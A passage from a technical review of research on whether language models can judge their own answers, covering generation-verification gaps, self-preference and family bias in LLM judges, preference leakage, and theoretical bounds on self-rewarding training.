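With $p = 0.5$, $t = 0.8$ and $u = 0.6$, accuracy rises from 50% to 57%, even though only 60% of the verdicts are right. Accuracy rises whenever the model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts everything, the gap is zero. If it rejects correct answers more often than wrong ones, as Large did with its leap years, the gap is negative.

Song and colleagues had each model write 128 answers per question and judge every answer once. They tried several ways of judging:

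- multiple choice, where the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct";
- written reasoning that ends in a score from 1 to 10;
- written reasoning that ends in a yes-or-no verdict;
- a knockout tournament, in which the model compares answers two at a time.

The models were base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, tested mainly on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The weakest models, including Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, had a zero or negative gap under nearly every method. Multiple choice also failed for some mid-sized models, while written reasoning produced a positive gap for all the medium and large ones. The gains were modest. In one comparison, Qwen-2 72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from any single method, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass three of them.

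A 2-point gain removes a fifth of the errors of a model that is right 90% of the time, but only a twenty-fifth of the errors of one that is right 50% of the time. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score. When models gave reasoned scores from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily and roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

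In tests with separate generators and verifiers, the gap grew as the verifier became stronger and the generator stayed the same. It shrank when only the generator became stronger, because a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot. This suggests why a larger model judging itself, which is stronger in both roles, may not gain more points even if it removes a larger share of its remaining errors.

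### The self-verification cliff

Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* seems to conclude the opposite, that as models get better at generating correct answers, their ability to choose them falls further behind. He tested two newer models on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Each model wrote eight solutions to every problem and then chose one. GPT-5.4-mini had at least one correct solution on 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one on only 41.9%, a difference Jain calls a cliff.

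He also reports that the model recovered 36% of its headroom. If headroom means the distance from the accuracy of one random sample, $s$, to the 54.7% that a perfect selector would reach, then

$$\frac{41.9 - s}{54.7 - s} = 0.36$$

and $s$ is about 34.7%. Self-selection therefore gained about 7 points and missed about 13 more. The 7 points count as a positive generation-verification gap under the definition in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which requires only that choosing among several answers beats taking a single one. Song and colleagues measure how far judging lifts a model above its starting point, and Jain measures how far it leaves the model below the best it could have done. Both distances can be large at once.

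As a model becomes more capable, the gain from selecting among its own answers and the shortfall from perfect selection can both grow. Suppose a stronger model than GPT-5.4-mini starts at 40% accuracy, reaches 50% by selecting among its samples, and has a correct answer among those samples on 66% of problems. It gains 10 points and falls 16 points short of perfect selection, and both figures are larger than GPT-5.4-mini's.

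Lucky guesses, which no judge could be expected to recognise, can't explain all of the missing 13 points. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so eight random guesses would include the right one less than 1% of the time. Some correct answers may still have come from faulty reasoning, and a judge that read it carefully would have had grounds to reject them.

Jain's evidence that the cliff widens with capability is thin. It comes from only two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, and the stronger generator had the larger absolute shortfall. Gemini recovered 43% of its headroom. His tests with outside judges are just as small. On 86 problems, a stronger judge from another model family made three more correct choices (3.5 points), and a weaker one made two fewer (2.3 points). Taking the most common of the eight answers didn't close the gap either.

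### Models that check while they solve

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with Song and colleagues' results. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models on nine datasets. Models gained least from judging their own answers, more from judging those of related models, and most from judging those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from judging their own answers, and the strongest families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained very little from it.

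Lu and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that were correct and subtracted the solver's accuracy. This resembles the gap, but it appears to pool all the questions in a dataset. A judge could therefore look useful by rejecting answers to hard questions, even if it didn't pick better answers to any given question. To check the measure, they had 12 models resample answers until a judge accepted one, up to ten times, and compared the actual gains with the predicted ones. The predictions were close to the actual gains, and became more accurate with more attempts.

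They attribute the minimal gains to newer reasoning models already checking their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Song and colleagues studied only base models from older families, so both findings may be right.

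That explanation is plausible, but a phrase count is weak support for it, because the families differ in much more than how often they write "wait". *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses in which most of this apparent checking had little effect on the final answer. Reasoning training may instead make a model's wrong solutions more convincing to the model itself. When Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after post-training, the trained versions solved more problems but also accepted more of their own wrong answers.

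*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers a way to separate a model's leniency towards itself from the difficulty of its errors. It had models check individual steps in solutions to open-ended mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so at least part of Gemini's trouble with its own solutions comes from how hard the errors are to spot, not from leniency.

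Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for correct solutions and the other for correct verdicts on its own solutions. They then tested how accurately each version judged solutions written by another model.

| Model | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
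|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems didn't teach the two smaller models in Chen and colleagues' study to judge solutions, but the 7-billion-parameter model's judging improved almost as much from training on solving as from training on judging. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to judge therefore holds only for the smaller models. Models trained only on judging solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. Averaged over six benchmarks, the largest model scored 38.4% after training on judging and 38.9% after training on solving, and the judging-trained version used about a quarter as many tokens. In both kinds of training, the rewards came from an answer key, so the judges learned from outside information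 that a model grading itself without a key would not have.

### A pre-registered test on unsolved problems

Some training proposals assume that a base model recognises valid reasoning better than it produces it, and could therefore teach itself. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, a 2026 paper, reports a pre-registered test of this assumption with Qwen2.5-1.5B on 51 AIME problems that the model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. Since the model never produced a right answer, even a modest ability to recognise sound reasoning would have shown that it judged better than it generated. The model met none of the pre-set criteria for success, and the researchers cancelled a planned run with a 7-billion-parameter model.

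The researchers then claimed that such models in general can't tell good reasoning from bad, based on 17 measurements on base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models of up to 72 billion parameters. A reviewer pointed out that the test left each solution's final answer visible after corrupting its reasoning, and scored only the probability the model assigned to that answer. A model could therefore read off the answer and ignore the reasoning. Four further experiments showed that models of every size the researchers could confirm do respond to errors in the reasoning, and that instruction tuning made yes-or-no verdicts about five times better at distinguishing sound solutions from corrupted ones.

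The original negative result still holds, but it applies to a very small model working on problems far too hard for it. On such problems, even a good judge can't improve the results by selecting among the samples, because none of them is correct.

### Work that a model can check

The usual reason to expect judging to be easier than generating comes from computer science, where many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. Filling in a large Sudoku can take a very long search, but checking a completed one only requires confirming that no number repeats in any row, column or block. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly and colleagues (2025) doubt that this argument applies to language models, because to the extent that a model retrieves something similar to what it has seen before instead of searching for a solution, the length of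 search a problem would require doesn't matter.

Song and colleagues tested the argument on 4×4 Sudokus and compared the results with those on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The figures below are for Qwen-2 models, with the gap in percentage points.

| Model size | Accuracy on facts | Gap on facts | Accuracy on Sudoku | Gap on Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
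| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On Sudoku, checking nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't help the smaller ones. Even a simple check is a procedure the model has to carry out correctly, cell by cell. Song and colleagues suggest that models check answers better in school mathematics because their pretraining data contains many worked checks of sums and few of Sudokus. The Sudoku and factual results aren't perfectly comparable, because the models reasoned in writing about the Sudokus but gave multiple-choice verdicts on the facts.

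Lu and colleagues found the same division with newer models and written reasoning throughout. Judging helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, and less on general and scientific knowledge. It also helped less on matrix multiplication, although that is pure calculation, because the obvious way to check the product is to multiply again.

### Facts

A factual answer has no intermediate steps to check. A model with a false belief gives a wrong answer and then approves it, as Large did with the year 1900. This would explain the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions.

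Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a large gap between models' ability to recognise facts and their ability to produce them. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a plant that cures a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. During training, they asked each model to supply the missing name and, separately, to say whether a given name was correct. All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When then trained on unrelated material, the models lost the ability to produce the facts much sooner than the ability to recognise them.

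Davidson and colleagues found the same order in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they tested the models on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognise the right figure for obscure, older items. They could only recognise it for better-documented items, and could do both for the best-documented ones. They could not do both for lottery numbers from any year.

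These results are compatible with the zero gaps because the experimenters supplied the correct answer, whereas a model judging its own answers has to produce it first. Suppose a model would recognise the plant's name nine times out of ten but never produces it in a hundred attempts. Its generation-verification gap is zero, even though it can judge the name when shown it. Recognition can help only with facts that the model sometimes gets right, and its wrong answers about those facts are names it already finds plausible, which are the hardest to reject.

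When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with a new answer to replace the old one, the models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted both. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was now wrong, and real news reports rarely indicate this either. A model that accepts both answers can't use its own judgments to filter out the obsolete one.

### Open-ended writing

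Davidson and colleagues distinguish both of these cases from an "aesthetic" gap, in which someone can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him. Models seem to have a similar gap, since they sometimes prefer a stronger model's answer to their own but can't match it. So models may well be better at judging than at writing here too, though this is difficult to measure.

The gap is a difference between two accuracies, but essays can't be marked correct or incorrect. Someone has to supply the scores, so the measurement depends on a preference oracle, as it did in the comparisons across models. Suppose a model drafts eight job application letters and picks the most formal. The gap will be positive if the scores come from a recruiter who likes formality, and negative if they come from one who finds it stiff. On an AIME problem, by contrast, two examiners would agree about which of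 the eight solutions reached the right number.

Headroom is also hard to measure for letters. Jain could count the problems on which at least one of eight answers was correct. A set of eight letters always has a best one, but how much better it is than the rest depends on who reads them. Li and colleagues reported 94.3% consistency for GPT-4 on a writing task, but the model only had to prefer its own rewrite of a sentence, such as a funnier version, to the original. Choosing the funniest of eight rewrites would be much harder.

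A model can check some things about a job application letter it has written, such as whether it is under 300 words, names the right company and answers every question in the advertisement. Whether the letter would persuade anyone to offer an interview depends on the reader, and the model's only evidence about that reader comes from the same training that shaped the letter.

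## Measurements of judges' bias towards their own and related models' answers

A judge may rate an answer higher because it resembles what the judge would have written. To test for this, researchers can show a judge and a group of people the same pairs, each including one of the judge's own answers, and compare how often the judge and the people pick that answer. The judge's rate alone doesn't show bias, because its answers may be better. If the judge picks its own answers 60% of the time and people pick them 55% of the time, the 5-point excess is evidence of self-preference. If people picked them 65% of the time, the judge would be underrating its own answers.

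*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen2.5 72B compare its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, but a panel of three other models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so the 52.3% isn't evidence that Qwen favoured its own answers.

Even when a judge does favour its own answers more than people do, the reason may not be that the answers are its own. A judge that prefers long answers more strongly than people do, and writes long ones itself, will favour its own answers, but it will favour anyone else's long answers too. A judge that gives scores may also score every model's answers, including its own, higher than people would. The studies below differ mainly in which of these explanations they can rule out.

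### Regression against human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers by nine models to 596 prompts, 5,364 answers in all. Three trained raters scored each answer on six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and faithfulness to the source text. The nine models then scored the same answers, and a regression split each judge's scores into parts:

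$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

Here $S$ is the average human score, $\delta_j$ is judge $j$'s leniency towards all models, and $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge follows the human scores. The judge's self-bias is $\gamma_j$, and its bias towards other models in its family is $\lambda_{F(j)}$. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the quality being scored, and random error. In the paper's illustration, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25, so an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

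The real effects were much smaller. Spiliopoulou and colleagues put the self-bias at around 0.02, on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, which is still enough to change which of two strong models comes first. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive self-bias, two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had a negative one, mostly on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

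The human scores are the weak point. Chance-corrected agreement between the raters averaged only 0.28, partly because nearly all the answers scored well. If the raters miss part of a strong model's advantage, a judge that detects it will score its own answers above the prediction, and the regression will count the difference as self-bias. For the same reason, a weak judge will seem biased against its own answers. This could explain some of the contrast between GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but probably not all of it, since the results were similar when judges from an outside model family supplied the reference scores.

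*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite bias in GPT-4o. It compared each judge's rating of its own answers with the average rating from the other judges. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, while GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. The percentages mean little because these are Elo ratings, which have no natural zero. But the conflicting results for GPT-4o suggest that a model's self-bias varies with the prompts, the competing models and the reference used for comparison.

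### A panel of models as the reference

Chen and colleagues used a panel of three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) in place of human raters, and measured how much more often a judge picked its own answers than the panel did. They checked the panel against people on 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The panel picked the larger model's answer 66% of the time and people picked it 63% of the time. The panel and the people agreed on 74% of the pairs.

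The main finding was that larger models are less biased. When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, the 0.5-billion-parameter model chose its own answers more often than the panel did by 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points. However, a judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time. If the panel preferred the smaller model's answers in 8.3% of pairs, random choice alone would produce the 41.7-point gap. So the trend may largely show that small models are bad judges.

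A fairer comparison uses three 32-billion-parameter models built on the same base. The excess was 2.6 points for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, 4.8 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and 0.6 for the reasoning model QwQ. With 500 pairs per test, differences this small could be due to chance, and they are not evidence that reasoning training removes the bias.

### Pairs of equal quality

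In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) first checked the competence of 20 newer models by testing them on pairs of answers with a large difference in quality. Seven models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time.

To measure bias, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score all 20 models' answers to 100 prompts, and kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each judge compared each pair in both orders, and its own answer counted as the winner only if the judge picked it both times. As a baseline, they subtracted from this win rate the rate at which the judge twice picked a designated answer when other models had written both.

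| Judge | Picks its own answer both times | Baseline | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 13 competent judges, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8, and three fell in between. Models that wrote better answers weren't reliably fairer judges. This needn't contradict the size trend in *Beyond the Surface*, if that trend mostly reflects incompetence at judging.

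Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although they claim it does. Each pair enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so every consistent verdict counts once as a win and once as a loss. The baseline is therefore half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever the judge's preferences. LongCat may simply prefer a style that it also writes in, and Claude may prefer styles other than its own. The answers are also only loosely matched in quality, since the two models that scored them differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer.

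The measured bias fell by 31.5% on average when four of the self-favouring judges chose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won most of these criteria won overall. LongCat's fall of 69.9% accounted for more than half of the improvement. Asking the judge to reason in writing first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

### Changing the judge and keeping the writer

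If LongCat's answers have an appealing style, judges from other families should prefer them too. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) is built around comparing the verdicts of judges from different families on the same answers. Four families of open models from 2024 answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pairing of families, with the answers shown in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own answers, so the study measures only family bias.

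A family's "support" is its share of wins, where both families get half a win if swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict. The last column shows the usual measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference (points) | Usual measure (points) |
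|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |

The usual measure of a judge's bias towards its own model family very closely follows the strength of that family's answers (a correlation of 0.95). By this measure, Qwen looks very biased and Yi perfectly fair. But although Yi's judge gave Yi slightly less than half of the wins, that was 7.6 points more than the other judges gave it.

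The average difference was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Part of this difference comes from the other judges' bias towards their own families. For example, when the Qwen judge compares a Yi answer with a Qwen one, its bias towards Qwen lowers Yi's support. If all four judges are equally biased, each raises its own family's chance of winning a comparison by about 5 points, and the other judges' bias accounts for the rest of the difference.

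Awuni and colleagues also checked whether the judges' family preference reflected real quality differences that the design had missed. Two human annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and adding their verdicts to a regression left the family effect almost unchanged (0.370 before, 0.382 after). The larger problem is that the judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed. Counting these as ties dilutes any family preference. On the stable pairs alone the difference was 21.1 points, but a disproportionate number of those pairs came from the Qwen judge, so that figure isn't a corrected estimate either.

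This is the most convincing of the four designs, because a style that every judge likes cannot produce the effect. However, it covers only old, open models, and it leaves out self-judging, so it can't show whether a judge favours its own answers more than those of related models.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared style

An early explanation for this bias was that judges recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this on summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were worse, but exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. Across the fine-tuned models, the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

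Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They measured recognition and preference from the probabilities the model assigned to its choices, and fine-tuning made those probabilities more extreme, which could move the two scores together. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, followed the same trend. The researchers took this as evidence against other explanations, but it could equally mean that something besides recognition affects both scores.

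In another test, the judge was told who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. Labels can therefore sway a judge, but they don't explain a preference for its own text when there are no labels. A judge's ability to recognise its own text also doesn't easily explain why it favours text from a related model.

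Familiarity explains both more naturally. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes it as a judge equating the quality of a text with the probability it assigns to each successive token. Awuni and colleagues measured these probabilities over the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, or typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

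They then added this difference to their regression, and the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In an otherwise even contest, that lowers a related model's chance of winning from 57% to 53%. The drop doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because a judge may find some answers both better and easier to predict for the same reason. Testing for causation would require making answers more or less predictable without changing their quality.

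Chen and colleagues came closer to such an experiment by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in an "attractive" or humorous style. The excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the attractive style, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5 7B with the humorous style. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations. The excess was then 2.1 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained on their own data.

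Both results are consistent with judges favouring a familiar style. But rewriting or shared training also makes the two answers more alike, which should bring the panel's verdict closer to an even split, so even a judge that chose at random would show a smaller excess. These explanations also overlap, because models trained on similar data write in similar styles and predict each other's text well.

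### Preference leakage

Many developers fine-tune a model on another model's answers. The student picks up its teacher's habits, and a judge related to the teacher may reward those habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of two base models on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students against each other.

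Their score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under the two teachers involved:

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

$W_{ii}$ is student $i$'s win rate when its own teacher judges, and $\bar{W}_i$ is its average win rate across the two teachers. If each of two students wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

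| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched students, 27.9% means that each wins about 64% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 36% when the other teacher is, so the choice of judge would decide which student looked better.

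Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score in the table involves Gemini. Because one student's win is the other's loss, the score measures only how far the two judges disagree, not which of them is biased. The table would look much the same if Gemini favoured its own student and the other two judges were neutral, or if GPT-4o and Llama had similar preferences. A third judge's verdicts on the same students could help separate these possibilities, but the score doesn't use them.

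The other findings fit the idea that students reproduce their teachers' style. The smallest students had the highest scores, perhaps because they learn surface features such as formatting more readily than content. Scores rose with the share of training data that came from the teacher and with how closely the teacher and judge were related. The effect was strongest on subjective questions. Judges also had trouble identifying their students' answers, another reason to doubt that recognition drives the bias.

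*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one family of models for evaluation as a precaution, although that family's training data may still overlap with other models' data. Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose subtracting the estimated bias where human scores exist. Zhang and colleagues instead train a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the consensus of all the judges, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. But if most of the judges share a preference or an error, the consensus will reflect it.

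### When the biased judge supplies the reward

In the leakage experiments, the judges only evaluated students after training. If a judge supplies the training signal, the effect of its bias depends on whose answers it compares. For example, if a DPO dataset contains answers by several models, a judge that favours one family will label that family's answers as better too often, and the generator will learn to imitate them.

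In on-policy training, however, a uniform bonus for the generator's answers has no effect, because the generator writes all the answers and only the differences between their scores matter.

However, the bonus might not be the same for every answer. If judges favour text to which they assign high probability, a model judging its own answers would give the largest bonus to its most typical ones. Training would make those answers more common, and the updated model would assign them even higher probability when it next acted as judge. Self-preference could then grow with each round, and the model's writing could become less varied.

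None of these experiments tests the prediction that the bias grows over successive rounds of training. Li and colleagues' main experiment used a single round of supervised fine-tuning, and the other studies measured judges whose weights stayed fixed or compared separately trained versions. Testing the prediction would require measuring the judge against an outside reference after every round, since a model's scores for its own answers could also rise because the answers are improving.

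## Theory of what a model can gain from its own judgments

A more basic objection to self-rewarding training is that a model can't learn anything from grading its own answers, because everything that goes into the grades is already in the model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect this objection to a result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let $H$ stand for what people want, $M$ for the model, and $M'$ for the same model after training on its own graded answers. If $M'$ depends on $H$ only through $M$, then

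$$I(H; M') \le I(H; M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Training of this kind can lose information about what people want but can't add any.

The condition doesn't always hold. Grading instructions written by people, such as the 16 principles Anthropic's researchers wrote for Constitutional AI, may contain information the model didn't have.

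Huang and colleagues offer a reply that holds even when no outside information is added. Mutual information measures what could be worked out in principle, regardless of how long it takes. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so writing them next to it adds no information, but it saves the reader the work of finding them. Self-training may likewise let a model give at once answers that it could previously find only by a long search.

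### Sharpening

Suppose we ask a model who wrote an obscure novel, and it produces the name one word at a time. It starts with "John" 60% of the time and "Mary" 40%. After "John" it is equally likely to write Hall, Reed or Webb, so each of those full names has a probability of 20%. After "Mary" it writes Stone 90% of the time, so Mary Stone has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step, produces one of the Johns even though Mary Stone is the most likely full name.

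Computing the probability of a name that is already written takes one multiplication. Finding the most likely answer is much harder when answers are long, because the number of possible answers multiplies with every word. Huang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that always solves it. So evaluating an answer can be easier than generating one, even when the evaluation is just the generator's own probability.

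Sharpening is their term for any process that shifts a model towards answers with a high self-reward, which is a score computed from the model alone. The score could be a prompted verdict, but their theorems use the log-probability of the whole answer:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

They analyse two ways to sharpen a model. The simpler one is rejection sampling, which draws N answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the most likely one. With eight samples, Mary Stone appears at least once with probability $1 - 0.64^8$, or 97%, so a model that learns these choices perfectly will name her 97% of the time instead of 36%.

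The other way is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. With this reward, the best possible generator's probabilities are the original ones raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescaled to add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 1, the probabilities are squared before rescaling, and the probability of Mary Stone rises to about 52%. If $\beta$ is 0.25, it rises to about 86%.

A model is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, it gives the base model's most likely answer with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A probability above one half is enough for many purposes, because each of the answer's tokens must then have more than half of the probability at its step, so greedy decoding will find the answer.

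The definition does not depend on who wrote the novel. If John Hall wrote it, sharpening with eight samples cuts the model's accuracy from 20% to under 3%. Sharpening would also lower Large's accuracy on its leap-year questions, where the wrong date is the more likely answer. The theorems show how to reach the most likely answer, and Huang and colleagues assume that this answer tends to be good.

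### How often the good answer has to appear

Sampling can't select an answer that never appears. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the likeliest answer $y^*$:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the most likely answer has a probability of 50% on nine prompts out of ten and 0.1% on the tenth. The coefficient is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1000$, or about 102, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth prompt. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs samples roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the most likely of N sampled answers comes close to that minimum.

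Reinforcement learning can avoid depending on coverage if it deliberately explores unusual answers, but only for families of models in which one answer's score is very useful for predicting the scores of others. The guarantee also requires the most likely answer's probability to exceed the second most likely's by a fixed margin. If two names have probabilities of 36% and 35%, their rewards are almost the same, so training does little to separate them. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it picks the more likely name whenever both appear among its samples.

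Long answers make the coverage requirement unrealistic if we take it literally. If each token in a 200-token solution has a probability of 90%, the whole solution has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, so it would take more than a billion samples on average to see that exact text. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results in which any answer nearly as likely as the most likely one counts.

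They tested the idea with seven models on six sets of mathematics, logic and science questions, drawing up to 50 answers per question and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability. This beat a single random answer for every combination of model and task. On every task, it also beat greedy decoding for at least one model, but not for all of them. GPT-3.5 got worse on school mathematics as the number of samples grew. Every extra word lowers an answer's probability, so the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B also got worse in some cases, because its probabilities were a poor guide to correctness.

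Fine-tuning on the selected answers then raised accuracy by a relative 2% to 19% over greedy decoding in four combinations of model and task. These gains are probably overstated, since the researchers chose combinations that already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run. They didn't test a prompted judge.

### Guarantees for repeated rounds

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many rounds of training. In each round, the current model generates two answers to each of $n$ prompts, and the reward for each answer is its log-probability under that model. A DPO-style update, with the current model as the reference, then fits the next model to the difference in reward between the two answers.

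After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, with high probability, at most about

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \quad \text{where } A = c^{-1/2} \text{ and } B_T = (1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}\,\kappa_0^{1/2}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model. The number $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run, on any prompt, gives to its own likeliest answer, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a likeliest answer and its runner-up. Both must stay above zero throughout. The KL penalty must also be weak, and the family of models must contain the ideal result of the update.

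The term $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while $A$ stays the same. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model, but a single update may not. They prove that, in the worst case, the share of prompts on which any single update fails is at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models in the family.

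The definitions weaken this conclusion. Since $c$ is a minimum over models that include the starting one, and $\kappa_0$ is the average of the reciprocal of the starting model's probabilities, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. With $c = 0.01$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\kappa_0$ at its largest possible value of 100, the sum $A + B_T$ is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10.

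A weak start makes $c$ small, which raises the part of the bound that further rounds don't reduce. If $\kappa_0$ is as large as $n$, which is when a single update is most likely to fail, then $c$ is at most $1/n$. Unless $\gamma$ is large, the bound then allows failure on every prompt, however many rounds there are. Real training might still do better, because this is only an upper bound.

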